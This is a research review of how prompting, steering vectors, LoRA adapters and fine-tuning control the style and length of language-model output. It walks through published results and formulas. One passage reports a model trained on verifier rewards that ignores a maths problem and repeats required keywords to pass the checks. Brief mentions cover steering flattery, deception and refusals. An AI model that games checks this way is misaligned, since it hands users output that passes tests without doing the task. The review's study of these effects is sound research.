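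The high scores for news are also misleading. Four of the models wrote the articles again without seeing any samples, and the same-author classifier still accepted 93% to 94% of them, presumably because it was responding mostly to subject and genre. Samples made more difference for email, raising the score from about 85% to 96%, and for blogs, raising it from 8–10% to 17–21%. Using ten samples instead of two changed little.

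These results don't show that models fail at ordinary style requests such as "write casually", which many different texts would satisfy. Far fewer texts would satisfy "write like this blogger", and the model has to infer which of the blogger's habits matter.

### How much the scoring could explain

Models also follow some length requests better than others. Claude always kept to Anand and Chattaraj's 50-word limit when that was the only constraint, while Vasileva's models rarely hit an exact total, though they usually had other instructions to follow as well. A lenient style judge can't explain this difference, because no style judge scores length. A defender of the objection could still reply that an exact total is a narrower target, so more texts will miss it.

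We can test this reply by giving partial credit. In Vasileva's benchmark, the pass rate for avoiding a forbidden word was 36 points higher than for writing an exact number of sentences. With credit for near misses, the gap shrinks to 26 points, so strict marking accounts for a little over a quarter of the original gap.

The best available figures for style itself come from Yun and colleagues' benchmark, where GPT-4.1 scored 16 points higher on soft requests than on hard constraints in general, and 29 points higher than on length and layout. If a stricter judge lowered the soft score by the 5 to 9 points that Xu and colleagues observed, the lead over hard constraints in general would shrink by about a third to just over half, and the lead over length and layout by at most a third.

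That second gap would close completely only if a stricter judge failed GPT-4.1 on about 30% of the soft requests it was credited with meeting. The people who checked Purpura and colleagues' judge disagreed with at most about 18% of its verdicts, and some of those disagreements may have been over texts it had wrongly failed. So lenient scoring could plausibly account for about a third of the advantage that broad style requests have over length, but probably not for most of it.

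## Adding a steering vector: which properties move

A prompted model may miss a word count because the instruction has too little effect on its activations. Researchers can test this with steering vectors, whose strength they can increase until the text starts to degrade. If a vector could set length as precisely as it sets tone, the difference in how well prompts control the two would be specific to prompting.

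### Building a vector

Subbiah and colleagues made the vectors for their 36 writing traits with a common recipe:

1. A strong language model, here Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes instructions that ask for the trait, instructions that forbid it, and everyday questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee.
2. The smaller target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. A model judge scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep answers above 50 as positive examples and answers below 50 as negative ones.
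3. Software builds the vector from the target model's activations, averaged over all the tokens of the answers in each group, and applies it while the model writes.

With h for the activations at the chosen layer, v for the steering vector and α for its strength, the last step amounts to:

v = (mean h with the trait) − (mean h without the trait)

new hₜ = hₜ + αv, at each token t

The formal and informal answers cover the same questions, so their topics largely cancel out when one average is subtracted from the other. In a toy model with two activations per token, formal answers might average (3, 1) and informal ones (1, 2). Subtracting the informal average from the formal one gives the vector (2, −1). A strength of 1.5 adds (3, −1.5) at every token, whether the model is on its fifth word or its ninety-fifth.

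Researchers can see which tokens a steering vector favours by multiplying it by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues did this for several formats and languages in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024). Their JSON vector favoured curly brackets and the word "json", and their German vector favoured short German words such as "die" and "im". Making such tokens more likely throughout a text could plausibly change its style.

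### How hard to push

Adding a steering vector weakly has no visible effect, and adding it very strongly produces repetition or nonsense. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) works towards a theory of the right strength, but researchers still find it by trial and error. Subbiah and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, then refined the best one in steps of 0.1. A model judge scored coherence from 0 to 100, and they chose the setting with the highest trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 75.

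People notice both effects of stronger steering. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model towards six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35, and asked 190 people to rate the texts from 0 to 7. The average rating rose from 0.75 to 4.86 for disgust and from 0.85 to 4.80 for fear. Sadness and anger rose less. Joy peaked at 4.63 at the second-highest strength, then fell to 3.83, and surprise never rose. Stronger steering also made the texts harder to understand. In pilot runs, strengths above 0.35 often ruined the text, so the researchers left them out. They found that a strength of about 0.15 worked reliably.

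*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), another version of the 50-behaviour study *What Can We Actually Steer?*, found the same pattern over a wider range of behaviours. As steering strength increased, trait scores rose, peaked and fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that strong, uniform steering also reduces coherence in Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model with 27 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

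Steering works better for requests that a text can meet to a degree, because the vector's strength is adjustable. A user who wants a slightly sadder paragraph can increase the strength a little. An exact word count is harder to reach this way because only one length is acceptable.

### Writing traits, new tasks and combinations

Subbiah and colleagues also steered screenplay form, third-person narration and conditional sentences badly. Along with rhyme, these traits ranked in the bottom ten for both models. The results for third-person narration and conditional sentences count against the idea that vectors work best for whatever a model already does often, because third-person statements are common in explanatory prose and sentences that begin with "if" are common in advice.

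Some traits were easy to steer in one model but hard to steer in another of similar size. Steering worked very well for emojis in Qwen but not in Llama, and the reverse was true for onomatopoeia. When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often wrote sensible text without the trait.

None of the 36 traits requires an exact count or a fixed vocabulary. "Capitals for emphasis" requires only that some words be in capitals, and the trait closest to a length request is a preference for short, punchy sentences or long, flowing ones. The study therefore compares only style requests and loose format requests, and it finds wide differences even among these.

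Subbiah and colleagues also obtained these scores under favourable conditions, testing each vector on the kind of question they had used to build it and with the judge they had used to tune it. They then applied the vectors to two practical tasks, writing emails and summarising documents. Many traits weakened, especially in summaries, perhaps because summaries are impersonal. Second-person narration and the use of headers transferred poorly in both models. But tweet style, which had scored among the worst in the first test, became much stronger.

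A different judge, GPT-4o, scored traits in the emails and summaries from −2 to 2, so some of the change could come from the grading. Either way, the ranking of traits isn't fixed, and a researcher who had tested only summaries would have made a different list of traits that steer well.

Combining vectors weakened them further. Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways of steering for two traits at once, again under the favourable conditions. The table shows how far the average trait score fell below the single-vector score and how coherent the text was, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

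| How the two vectors were combined | Qwen: trait score lost | Qwen: coherence | Llama: trait score lost | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added together after removing their overlap | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Each applied at a different layer | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Averaged at their tuned strengths | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Scaled to equal length and averaged, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
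| Scaled to equal length and averaged, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

A single vector scored between 72 and 77 on average, so adding a second reduced the effect by about a fifth to a half. Only the equal-length methods kept the text coherent, and one trait often dominated the other. With four vectors on the email and summary tasks, most methods either didn't express the traits or scored negative. The researchers had not retuned the strength for each number of vectors, and retuning it might recover some of the loss. Even so, a user who wants a formal, concise email with bullet points can ask for all three in a prompt, while steering requires balancing three vectors that interfere with one another.

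### Personalities, personas and capital letters

Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours range from punctuation habits to impersonations of Marie Curie. They built each vector from 200 examples, applied it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-4.1 score the results. Besides GPT-4, they also prompted Llama 3.1 8B itself, which allows a fairer comparison. (One of their charts names an older Llama model as the baseline, so the match isn't certain.)

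Steering did slightly better than the Llama prompt for personality traits such as extraversion (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) and for misaligned behaviours such as flattery and deception (71.3 against 69.4). It did much worse for stock characters such as pirates and vegan advocates (67.1 against 88.7), and even worse for public figures (51.4 against 89.1).

Bas and Novak think this is because a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge. A cheerful answer needs a different tone, while an answer in the character of Marie Curie needs facts about her life and work. The model scored well on the same figures when prompted, so presumably it had the facts and the vector failed to make it use them.

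Part of the result could instead be due to steering too strongly. Steered answers averaged only 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Their average for relevance was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Subbiah and colleagues would have rejected any setting with such a low coherence score. A persona needs a sustained and sensible answer, so it may suffer more from damaged text than a mood does. The ranking of which behaviours are easiest to steer also differed between the study's tests. In the test of different strengths, stock characters and style cues reached the highest peaks and personality traits peaked lower, but in the comparison with prompts this order was reversed. Public figures did worst in both.

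Results varied most for style and format cues. Steering worked well for double spacing, but for capital letters it often scored below the prompted baseline. Bas and Novak take this as evidence that steering is unreliable for more complex rules of form. However, writing in capitals is hardly more complex than double spacing, and other researchers have steered letter case successfully.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered letter case in a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. A difference-of-means vector produced all-lowercase text 96% of the time, compared with 80% for a written instruction. For all-uppercase text, the vector worked 66% of the time and the instruction 70%. A vector may suit letter case because the rule applies equally to every word. The failure in Bas and Novak's study could come from the model, the steering strength or their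 use of a single layer for all 50 behaviours.

### Steering for hard constraints

Letter case is a hard constraint if the whole text must comply. In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues tried to steer four small open models (Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B, and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2) to meet such constraints. They built their vectors from prompts instead of finished answers. They took the same request with and without an instruction, such as "list some facts about Lionel Messi" with or without a demand for JSON, and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to write. They then averaged the differences between these activations to get the vector. For formats, they adjusted the vector's strength at each token to bring the activations to the level typical of prompts that contain the instruction.

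Without a written instruction, the models met about 10% of the format constraints by accident, for instance by writing a sentence with no commas. Steering raised this to about 30%. With a written instruction alone, they met 60% to 90%, and adding the vector clearly helped two of the four models. Phi-3 improved a lot on lowercase text and on highlighting parts of an answer, but the vector was less reliable when the model had to finish with a particular sentence, because that sentence differed from prompt to prompt and an average over many prompts doesn't contain any one of them.

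The 30% figure partly reflects an early method. When Heyman and Vandeputte reran the test in 2026, Stolfo and colleagues' technique scored between 20% and 39%. They then trained a more flexible kind of steering to imitate successful prompts. It pushes in one direction at each layer, but a small function uses the activations at each token to set the strength of the push. This raised compliance to between 55% and 72%, depending on the model and whether they steered one layer or all of them. Written instructions scored between 62% and 86%.

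Five of the twelve format types in the test require a specific detail, such as the number of sections, and one vector for "use several sections" can't supply that number. On the other seven, the all-layer version did better than the written instruction for three of the four models. Vectors can therefore compete with prompts on constraints that are the same every time, but they do worse when each request contains its own number or phrase, such as "exactly 100 words".

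A high score doesn't guarantee usable output. Xie's vector for JSON met the constraint 98% of the time without a written instruction, but every output began with the word "fastjson", which would have to be removed before another program could read the result.

Adding a single vector for obeying instructions in general doesn't seem to help models follow constraints they already often fail to meet. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) tested one on rules about keywords, length, format and punctuation. Overall accuracy fell from 30% to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 21% to 9% in a small Qwen model, and rose from 28% to 30% in a larger Qwen model.

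#### Length

A separate vector for every possible length would be impractical, so Stolfo and colleagues built one for conciseness, from prompts with and without requests such as "the answer should be brief". They then varied its strength. These are the lengths of Phi-3's answers to one request for a film plot:

| Strength | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
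| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

The vector also shortened answers to 50 other prompts, and a vector for verbosity lengthened them. Length therefore responds to steering by degrees, much as emotional tone does. But the strength setting doesn't specify a word count. A strength between 10 and 20 would probably bring this film plot to about 100 words, but another prompt might need a different strength, and the researchers found no fixed relation between strength and number of sentences.

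Stolfo and colleagues also set upper limits of one to five sentences in the prompt, and the conciseness vector improved compliance with all five limits. We would expect this from a general push towards brevity, because any answer within the limit passes.

In the more demanding test, the researchers made vectors from instructions to answer in an exact number of sentences, from one to five, and applied them while the prompt contained the same instruction. Compliance improved significantly for four of the five numbers. This shows that a vector can reinforce a written instruction, but not that it can set an exact length without one. If the unsteered answers tended to be too long, any vector that shortened them could have produced much of the gain.

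Stolfo and colleagues' two-dimensional plot of the length vectors fits that reading. The vectors lie roughly along a line, with requests for concise answers at one end and requests for more sentences at the other. The vector for four sentences may therefore carry more information about being fairly long than about the number four. The same may also be true of a length direction found with a linear probe.

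Five sentences is also a small total. Vasileva found that even prompted models do well on exact sentence counts when they have nothing else to track, so success here is weak evidence that steering can hit a target of 100 words.

#### Required and forbidden words

Stolfo and colleagues made a vector for each required word, using 20 examples per word. Adding a word's vector made Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma model use that word more often, with or without a written instruction. The quality of the answers barely changed.

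Vectors built from prompts that say not to use a word often favoured that word instead of suppressing it. The vector for avoiding "fish", for instance, favoured "fish" and "marine". A prompt that forbids a word also mentions it, and the mention seems to affect the activations more than the "not" does.

The researchers solved this by building a vector for including the word, then subtracting it. In one example, a model that had been told to avoid "step" wrote "By following these steps" anyway. With the vector subtracted, it wrote about following a "comprehensive guide". Stronger subtraction removed forbidden words more often but gradually lowered answer quality.

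This method works one word at a time. To confine a text to the 1,000 most common English words, it would have to push away from every other English word, and when Subbiah and colleagues combined just two vectors, the steering became much weaker or the text much less coherent. Xie looked for a more general mechanism for required words but didn't find one. He used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, and the most active features were almost the same whether or not the prompt required a word. The tool may have missed the relevant feature, but vectors for letter case and JSON left much clearer traces.

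### When a property has a coherent direction

A steering vector is an average of the differences between paired examples, so it can only represent what those differences have in common. If two pairs both give the difference (2, 0), their average is (2, 0), which matches both. If one pair gives (2, 0) and the other gives (0, 2), the average is (1, 1), which matches neither well. When many differences are scattered like this, their average may point in a direction that suits few of them.

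In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether this explains why steering works poorly for some behaviours. They used 36 sets of two-choice questions about personality, ethics, politics and the conduct of AI assistants. On each of 250 questions, they subtracted Llama 2 7B's activations at an answer that didn't show the behaviour from its activations at one that did, then averaged the differences to get a steering vector. They then measured whether the vector made the desired answer more likely on 500 other questions.

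Adding the steering vector made the desired answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

Two measurements predicted which behaviours would steer well. One was how closely the individual differences agreed in direction with their average. The other was how cleanly the two groups of answers separated along the steering direction. For this, the researchers placed every answer on a line running from the average negative answer to the average positive one, and calculated

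d′ = |m₊ − m₋| ÷ √((s₊² + s₋²) ÷ 2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the two groups' mean positions and s₊² and s₋² their variances. A high value means that the groups are far apart compared with the spread within each.

Bas and Novak tested whether behaviours with a larger average difference between positive and negative examples steered better, and found almost no relationship, with a correlation of −0.05. This is compatible with the previous result, which divided the difference by the spread, because a large average difference is of little use if the individual examples are scattered widely around it.

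Braun and colleagues built steering vectors for each behaviour from seven types of training prompt, using different combinations of instructions, worked examples and ready-made answers. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but they succeeded and failed on largely the same behaviours. This suggests that the difficulty lies more in how the model represents the behaviour than in the training prompts.

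*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis posted online in 2026, extends the analysis using the same model and questions, so it isn't an independent replication. On the six most steerable behaviours, about 10% to 23% of answers moved the wrong way, depending on the method used to make the vector. On the six least steerable, about half did, so steering was no better than chance.

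Braun argues that adding the same vector every time is too simple for these behaviours because the model represents them non-linearly. This may be right, but the thesis shows only that a linear approximation fails, and doesn't identify the non-linear structure. Braun also reports that linear classifiers could separate the positive and negative examples with little overlap, even for behaviours that steered badly. This is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, because each activation has 4,096 numbers and the classifiers had only 1,000 examples, so they could almost always find a linear boundary that separated their training examples.

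A property can also be present in the activations and have no effect on the text. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored concepts by how directly the model's output uses them. The score predicted how well steering worked, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 across five models. Steering had no effect on some concepts that were clearly present in the activations but not aligned with the output. Similarly, a model's activations could contain an estimate of its word count, and steering that estimate could still fail to end the text on time.

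Results from multiple-choice questions don't always hold for free writing, however. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) took three behaviours that responded to steering on multiple-choice questions and tested them again in open-ended answers. Flattery still rose and fell as intended. Steering against refusals made them rarer, but steering towards them didn't make them more common. Invented facts increased slightly with steering in either direction. Braun's predictors may well apply to writing style, but the 36 sets of questions don't include formality, length or vocabulary.

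Heyman and Vandeputte tested format more directly by comparing the activations of steered models with those of models given a written instruction. For several kinds of format instruction, training barely brought the two sets of activations closer together, even though the steering strength could vary from token to token. They conclude that steering in a single direction can't reproduce the prompt's effect in those cases. Style isn't always simple either. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) found that the directions for different aspects of an author's style partly conflict, so just averaging them fails.

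However, steering could control the output without matching the prompt's effect on the activations. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained the steering only to make the desired text more probable, compliance with format instructions usually improved. In the single-layer version for Phi-3, it rose from 29% to 63%.

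## Changing the weights for style and for length

Fine-tuning can make a model much better at keeping to a requested length, mainly when the training depends on word counts. Even then, the model rarely hits the exact total, so length remains harder to control than style, though by a smaller margin.

### The LoRA update

At each token, a layer of the model multiplies its input activations x by large matrices of weights. For such a matrix, W, the two small matrices of a LoRA adapter, A and B, add a second term:

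output = Wx + BAx

The matrix A reduces the activations to a few numbers, often eight, and B expands these back to full size. If W has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, it holds about 6.6 million weights, while an adapter that uses eight numbers adds about 41,000.

Because the added term contains x, the adapter's effect depends on what the model is processing. Suppose x has two numbers, A is the row (1, 0) and B is the column (2, −1). If x is (3, 1), then Ax is 3 and the adapter adds (6, −3). If x is (0, 1), then Ax is 0 and the adapter adds nothing. A fixed steering vector would add the same amount both times.

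An adapter could therefore help a model end a text at the right length, provided the model's activations contain an estimate of how many words it has written. Adapters in earlier layers might also learn to make that estimate more accurate.

### Learning a style from examples

Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, tried three ways of changing the style of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. One was a prompt asking for the style of Cervantes in *Don Quixote*, and another was a LoRA adapter trained on news headlines. The third left the model alone but used a table of how often each token follows the one or two before it in a chosen body of text. Software used these frequencies to adjust the model's token scores at each step:

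new score of token i = old score + λ × Σ wₙ log Pₙ(i | preceding tokens)

Here λ sets the strength, Pₙ is the probability from the table and wₙ gives more weight to longer sequences. Ahmed measured style fit by how well the same kind of table predicted the output. The prompt improved the fit to *Don Quixote* by 76.7%, and the adapter improved the fit to the headlines by 93.3%. The table method improved the fit to *Don Quixote* by 24.7% at its best setting, but no setting helped with headlines or scientific abstracts.

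Ahmed didn't train an adapter on *Don Quixote* or prompt for headlines, so the first two figures don't show that LoRA beats prompting. The measure is also a poor guide to style. In one example, a passage that repeated the same sentences about rain and waves scored better than the model's ordinary, coherent story. The best-scoring text in that set of examples, from the Cervantes prompt, featured a knight with a sword but was in plain modern English.

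The weak result for the table method may come from its formula. The log of a probability is never positive, and the software changed only the scores of tokens listed in the table. As written, the formula therefore makes words typical of the corpus less likely and doesn't change the others. That would explain why the share of output tokens that were common in the headlines fell from 83% to 45% at high strength.

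*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters and steering vectors on the same task. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had to write the abstract of a machine-learning paper in the author's style, given the paper's outline and three of the author's other abstracts. In one method, the researchers trained a single LoRA adapter on many authors' work and put the three abstracts in the prompt. In two others, a separate network read the three abstracts and produced either a steering vector or a LoRA adapter for that author.

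A classifier then predicted the author of each abstract, and a model judge compared the abstract with the author's real one for the same paper. The table gives results for 203 authors whose other work was in the training data and 328 whose work was not.

| Method | Right author, known authors | Preferred to real abstract | Right author, new authors | Preferred to real abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
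| No information about the author | 31.0% | 97.9% | 22.9% | 97.4% |
| Three abstracts in the prompt | 28.1% | 91.5% | 18.3% | 90.2% |
| Steering vector computed directly | 34.5% | 94.3% | 26.2% | 95.1% |
| Predicted steering vector | 35.0% | 89.6% | 28.4% | 87.5% |
| Predicted adapter | 36.5% | 91.3% | 31.4% | 95.5% |
| Shared adapter and three abstracts | 49.8% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 39.0% |
| The author's real abstract | 53.2% | – | 41.5% | – |

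The classifier relied partly on subject matter, so it identified the author 31% of the time even when the model had no information about that person. It attributed only 53% of real abstracts correctly, so the shared adapter's 49.8% is close to the most any method could achieve. Putting the three abstracts in the prompt did worse than leaving them out.

The judge preferred the shared adapter's abstracts only 38% of the time, down from 98%, so Popp and colleagues conclude that the adapter loses quality as it gains style. But a perfect imitation would score about 50%, since the judge would have no reason to choose either text. Much of the fall could therefore come from the abstracts sounding more human, because the judge favours text written by models. The rest probably reflects a real loss of quality, as the researchers also found frequent repetition.

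The study offers little evidence that style control needs an effect that varies from token to token. When the predicted adapter and the predicted vector acted on the same three layers, they scored 36.5% and 34.0% for known authors, a difference of about five abstracts. The judge preferred the vector's abstracts. The study also didn't test whether the predicted changes suited particular authors or just made the text sound more human.

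### Arithmetic with weights

Researchers can also combine the weights of models they have already trained. *Editing models with task arithmetic* (2023) describes the basic operation, which is to subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones. The result is a direction of change that researchers can add to a model or subtract from it.

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, applied this idea to formality, simplicity, politeness, sentiment and humour. For each trait, they trained two LoRA adapters for Llama 2 7B on opposite kinds of text, such as formal and informal, then mixed the resulting weights:

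θ(α) = αθ₊ + (1 − α)θ₋

An α of 0 gives the informal model, 1 gives the formal one, and 0.5 gives a model halfway between them. As α rose from 0 to 1, a classifier's scores for all five traits rose smoothly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores differed by only 0.05 on average from those of models trained on a matching mixture of the two kinds of text. Values of α somewhat outside this range also worked, but below about −1 or above about 2 the text deteriorated, much as it does when a steering vector is too strong.

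This study didn't cover length, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) included it as one of five styles in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B on concise and verbose answers and mixed their weights in the same way. In ordinary chat, average length followed the mixing value about as closely (normalised squared error 0.013) as sentiment (0.015) and politeness (0.016) did. Reading difficulty and sentence complexity followed it more closely, with errors of about 0.001.

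Length therefore behaves much like a style when the request is only for longer or shorter text and the score is averaged over many answers. *LACONIC* (2026) also controls only the average length, not the length of a particular answer. It trains a model to complete tasks within a token budget and adjusts the length penalty based on the length of the latest batch of responses.

### Training on word limits

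Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, trained Llama models to obey a maximum length stated in the prompt. They started with 3,200 prompts, each with two human-written answers that people had ranked. Their method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred answer in a pair more probable relative to the other.

To teach limits, the researchers turned each pair into two new ones, leaving out pairs of nearly equal length. Suppose that people preferred a 150-word answer to a 100-word one:

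- If the prompt says "160 words or less", both answers comply and the 150-word answer remains the preferred one.
- If the limit is a random number between 100 and 150, such as 120, the 150-word answer breaks it and the 100-word answer becomes the preferred one.

The two new pairs differ only in the number in the prompt, so the model has to use that number to tell which answer is better. When people had preferred the shorter answer, it stayed preferred in both new pairs.

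In the main test, each limit was the length of the shortest of three strong models' answers to the same question. Llama 2 70B exceeded the limit 65.8% of the time after ordinary preference training, 45.0% after training with a general penalty for length, and 7.1% after training with the new pairs. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time, but that result dates from 2024.

The training also worked for limits much tighter than most of those in the examples. When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth, the specially trained model broke fewer than 10% of them, while the ordinary model broke nearly all. A similar method for minimum lengths reduced violations by Llama 3 8B from 19.8% to 3.2%.

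A model can meet these limits without matching the exact number. When asked for handwriting advice in at most 20, 40 and 80 words, one of the trained models wrote 12, 31 and 70. It had clearly learned to adjust its length to the number, but all three answers would have failed if the request had been for exactly 20, 40 or 80 words.

### Aiming at an exact length

Samuel, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *CIE*, changed the form in which a model receives its target. A model converts each token of a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. CIE learns one embedding for the shortest permitted length and one for the longest, then represents any target c as a mixture of the two:

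embedding(c) = α × shortest + (1 − α) × longest

α = (longest length − c) ÷ (longest length − shortest length)

If the permitted range were 0 to 200 words, the embedding for 50 words would be three-quarters "shortest" and one-quarter "longest". Nearby targets get similar embeddings, so training on 50-word answers should also help with 52-word ones. The researchers added this embedding to the instruction and fine-tuned all of the model's weights on answers of up to 200 words, using each answer's true length as its target.

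The experiment used 1,000 instructions, each with ten target lengths from 20 to 200 words, and compared CIE with a prompt that asked the untrained model for "exactly" that many words.

| Model | Within 10%, prompt | Within 10%, CIE | Exact, prompt | Exact, CIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 72% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 68% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 15% | 63% | 0.9% | 4.8% |

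CIE brought many more answers close to the target length, but about 95% still did not match it exactly. The exact matches could be due to chance, because between 4% and 5% of all answers would have been exact if those within 10% of the target had been spread evenly over the lengths in that range. The embedding seems to influence roughly how much the model writes without helping it stop at the right word.

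Some of the improvement probably comes from the extra training rather than the mixed embedding. A fairer comparison is with Ruler, an earlier method that gives the model a special token for the requested length. After training on the same data, Llama 3 8B came within ten words of the target 66% of the time with CIE and 49% with Ruler.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, used reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and the training makes the better ones more probable. For a target of c words and an answer of L words, the score was:

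reward = max(0, 1 − |L − c| ÷ c)

A 90-word answer to a request for 100 words would therefore earn 0.9. The researchers also showed the model its own answers, asked how many words they contained and trained it to give the correct number. The training targets ranged from 10 to 4,000 words. The table shows how far answers deviated from the requested length, as a percentage of that length.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Length reward | Length reward and counting practice |
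|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% | 66% | 31% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% | 60% | 17% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 62% | 22% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 45% | 20% | 13% |

On a separate test with shorter targets, the full method reduced the average error from 12–29 words to 5–8. That is a large improvement, but a model that is usually off by several words will still fail most requests for an exact word count.

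Counting practice alone barely changed the length scores. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 46.0 to 46.8 out of 100, and the similar Llama model went from 40.9 to 40.7. When the researchers gave the models counting practice before the length reward, scores were 3.9 points higher on average than with the reward alone. Doing both at the same time added another 3.0 points.

Zhang and colleagues infer that a model needs both a sense of length and training in how to act on it. This fits the idea that keeping a running count is part of the difficulty, though the model practiced by counting finished text. The counting practice may also have helped by slowing a loss of variety in the model's answers. With the reward alone, the answers soon became less varied, which left the training fewer alternatives to learn from.

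### Why copying good examples isn't enough

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, made length control worse in all four models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Yuan and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B still broke 46.7% of word limits after supervised fine-tuning alone on suitable answers. *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (2025) also reports that fine-tuned models follow explicit length instructions poorly.

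One possible reason, suggested by Zhang and colleagues, is that a model trained this way sees only answers of the right length. A 120-word example doesn't show the model that 135 words would have been wrong, whereas a reward or a ranked pair does. The researchers add that very long answers may have dominated the training.

CIE also uses supervised fine-tuning, so its results count against the idea that this method can't teach length at all. Ruler made length control worse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments but improved it in Samuel and colleagues' tests, where the share of Gemma 7B's answers within ten words of the target rose from 16% to 62%. Samuel and colleagues used answers of up to 200 words and kept short and long ones about equally common, while Zhang and colleagues' targets went up to 4,000. The range and balance of lengths in the examples may matter as much as the training method.

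### Rewards from verifiers

Reinforcement learning can use any constraint that a program can check, not just length. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts with up to six constraints and rewarded them for passing the checks. The table shows the accuracy of Tülu 3 8B, an open model based on Llama 3.1, on types of constraint used in training and on IFBench, a test of 58 new constraints.

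| Type of constraint | Part of the training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper or lower case | Yes | 83% | 92% |
| Keywords | Yes | 79% | 95% |
| Length | Yes | 69% | 89% |
| Counts, such as how many numbers to include | No | 45% | 53% |
| Rules about words | No | 7% | 48% |
| Rules about sentences | No | 13% | 37% |

Length improved more than keywords did, which cut the gap between them from 11 points to 6. The remaining gap would probably be wider for exact totals, because these length constraints include easier requests, such as writing "at least" or "at most" a given number.

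How well the models followed numerical limits also depended on the limits they were trained on. Models trained on one range, such as 20 to 40 sentences, and tested on another, such as 1 to 20, scored consistently lower than models trained and tested on the same range. Training on a wider range worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better.

Pyatkin and colleagues included only constraints that a program can check, so their results can't be compared with results for tone. *VerIF* (2025) covers both hard and soft constraints, and compares ways of checking each kind for use in reinforcement learning. In its first experiments, models scored over 20% higher on an older set of checkable instructions when they had 64 attempts at each prompt instead of one. This suggests that such training works because models can already produce correct answers some of the time, and rewards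 can make those answers more common. Training may help less with exact lengths if models succeed only by chance, since there is then no reliable method to reinforce.

Rewarding only what a verifier can check also encourages models to neglect everything else. In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, the prompt contained a maths problem about a flower shop and instructions to use certain keywords and write at least 972 words. The trained model ignored the problem and repeated the keywords over and over.

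Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, a general test of answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after the training. When the researchers added a reward for overall quality, the score recovered to 31.6, but accuracy on the new constraints dropped from 45% to 30%, only about five points above its level before the training.

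## How accurately models hit a requested length

Even after training on word counts, models come close to a requested length far more often than they hit it exactly. Whether a near miss counts as a failure depends on the request, which might be for exactly 100 words, at most 100, at least 100, or between 90 and 110. Even a writer who can't count would find some of these requests easier than others.

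### Four requests, one imprecise writer

Suppose a writer estimates length without counting words and, when aiming for 100, is equally likely to produce any total from 80 to 120. Only one of these 41 possible lengths is exactly 100, so the writer meets the exact request about 2% of the time. The writer lands within 10 words of the target about 51% of the time, since 21 of the 41 lengths are between 90 and 110.

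A writer whose totals fall within 20 words of its target can always meet a maximum or a minimum by leaving a margin. To meet "at most 100 words", it can aim for 80 and produce 60 to 100, and to meet "at least 100 words", it can aim for 120 and produce 100 to 140. An exact total leaves no room for a margin, and with a range the writer can do no better than aim for the middle.

A model may have to leave something out to stay under a maximum length, and finding enough material to reach a minimum is hard when the text must be several thousand words long.

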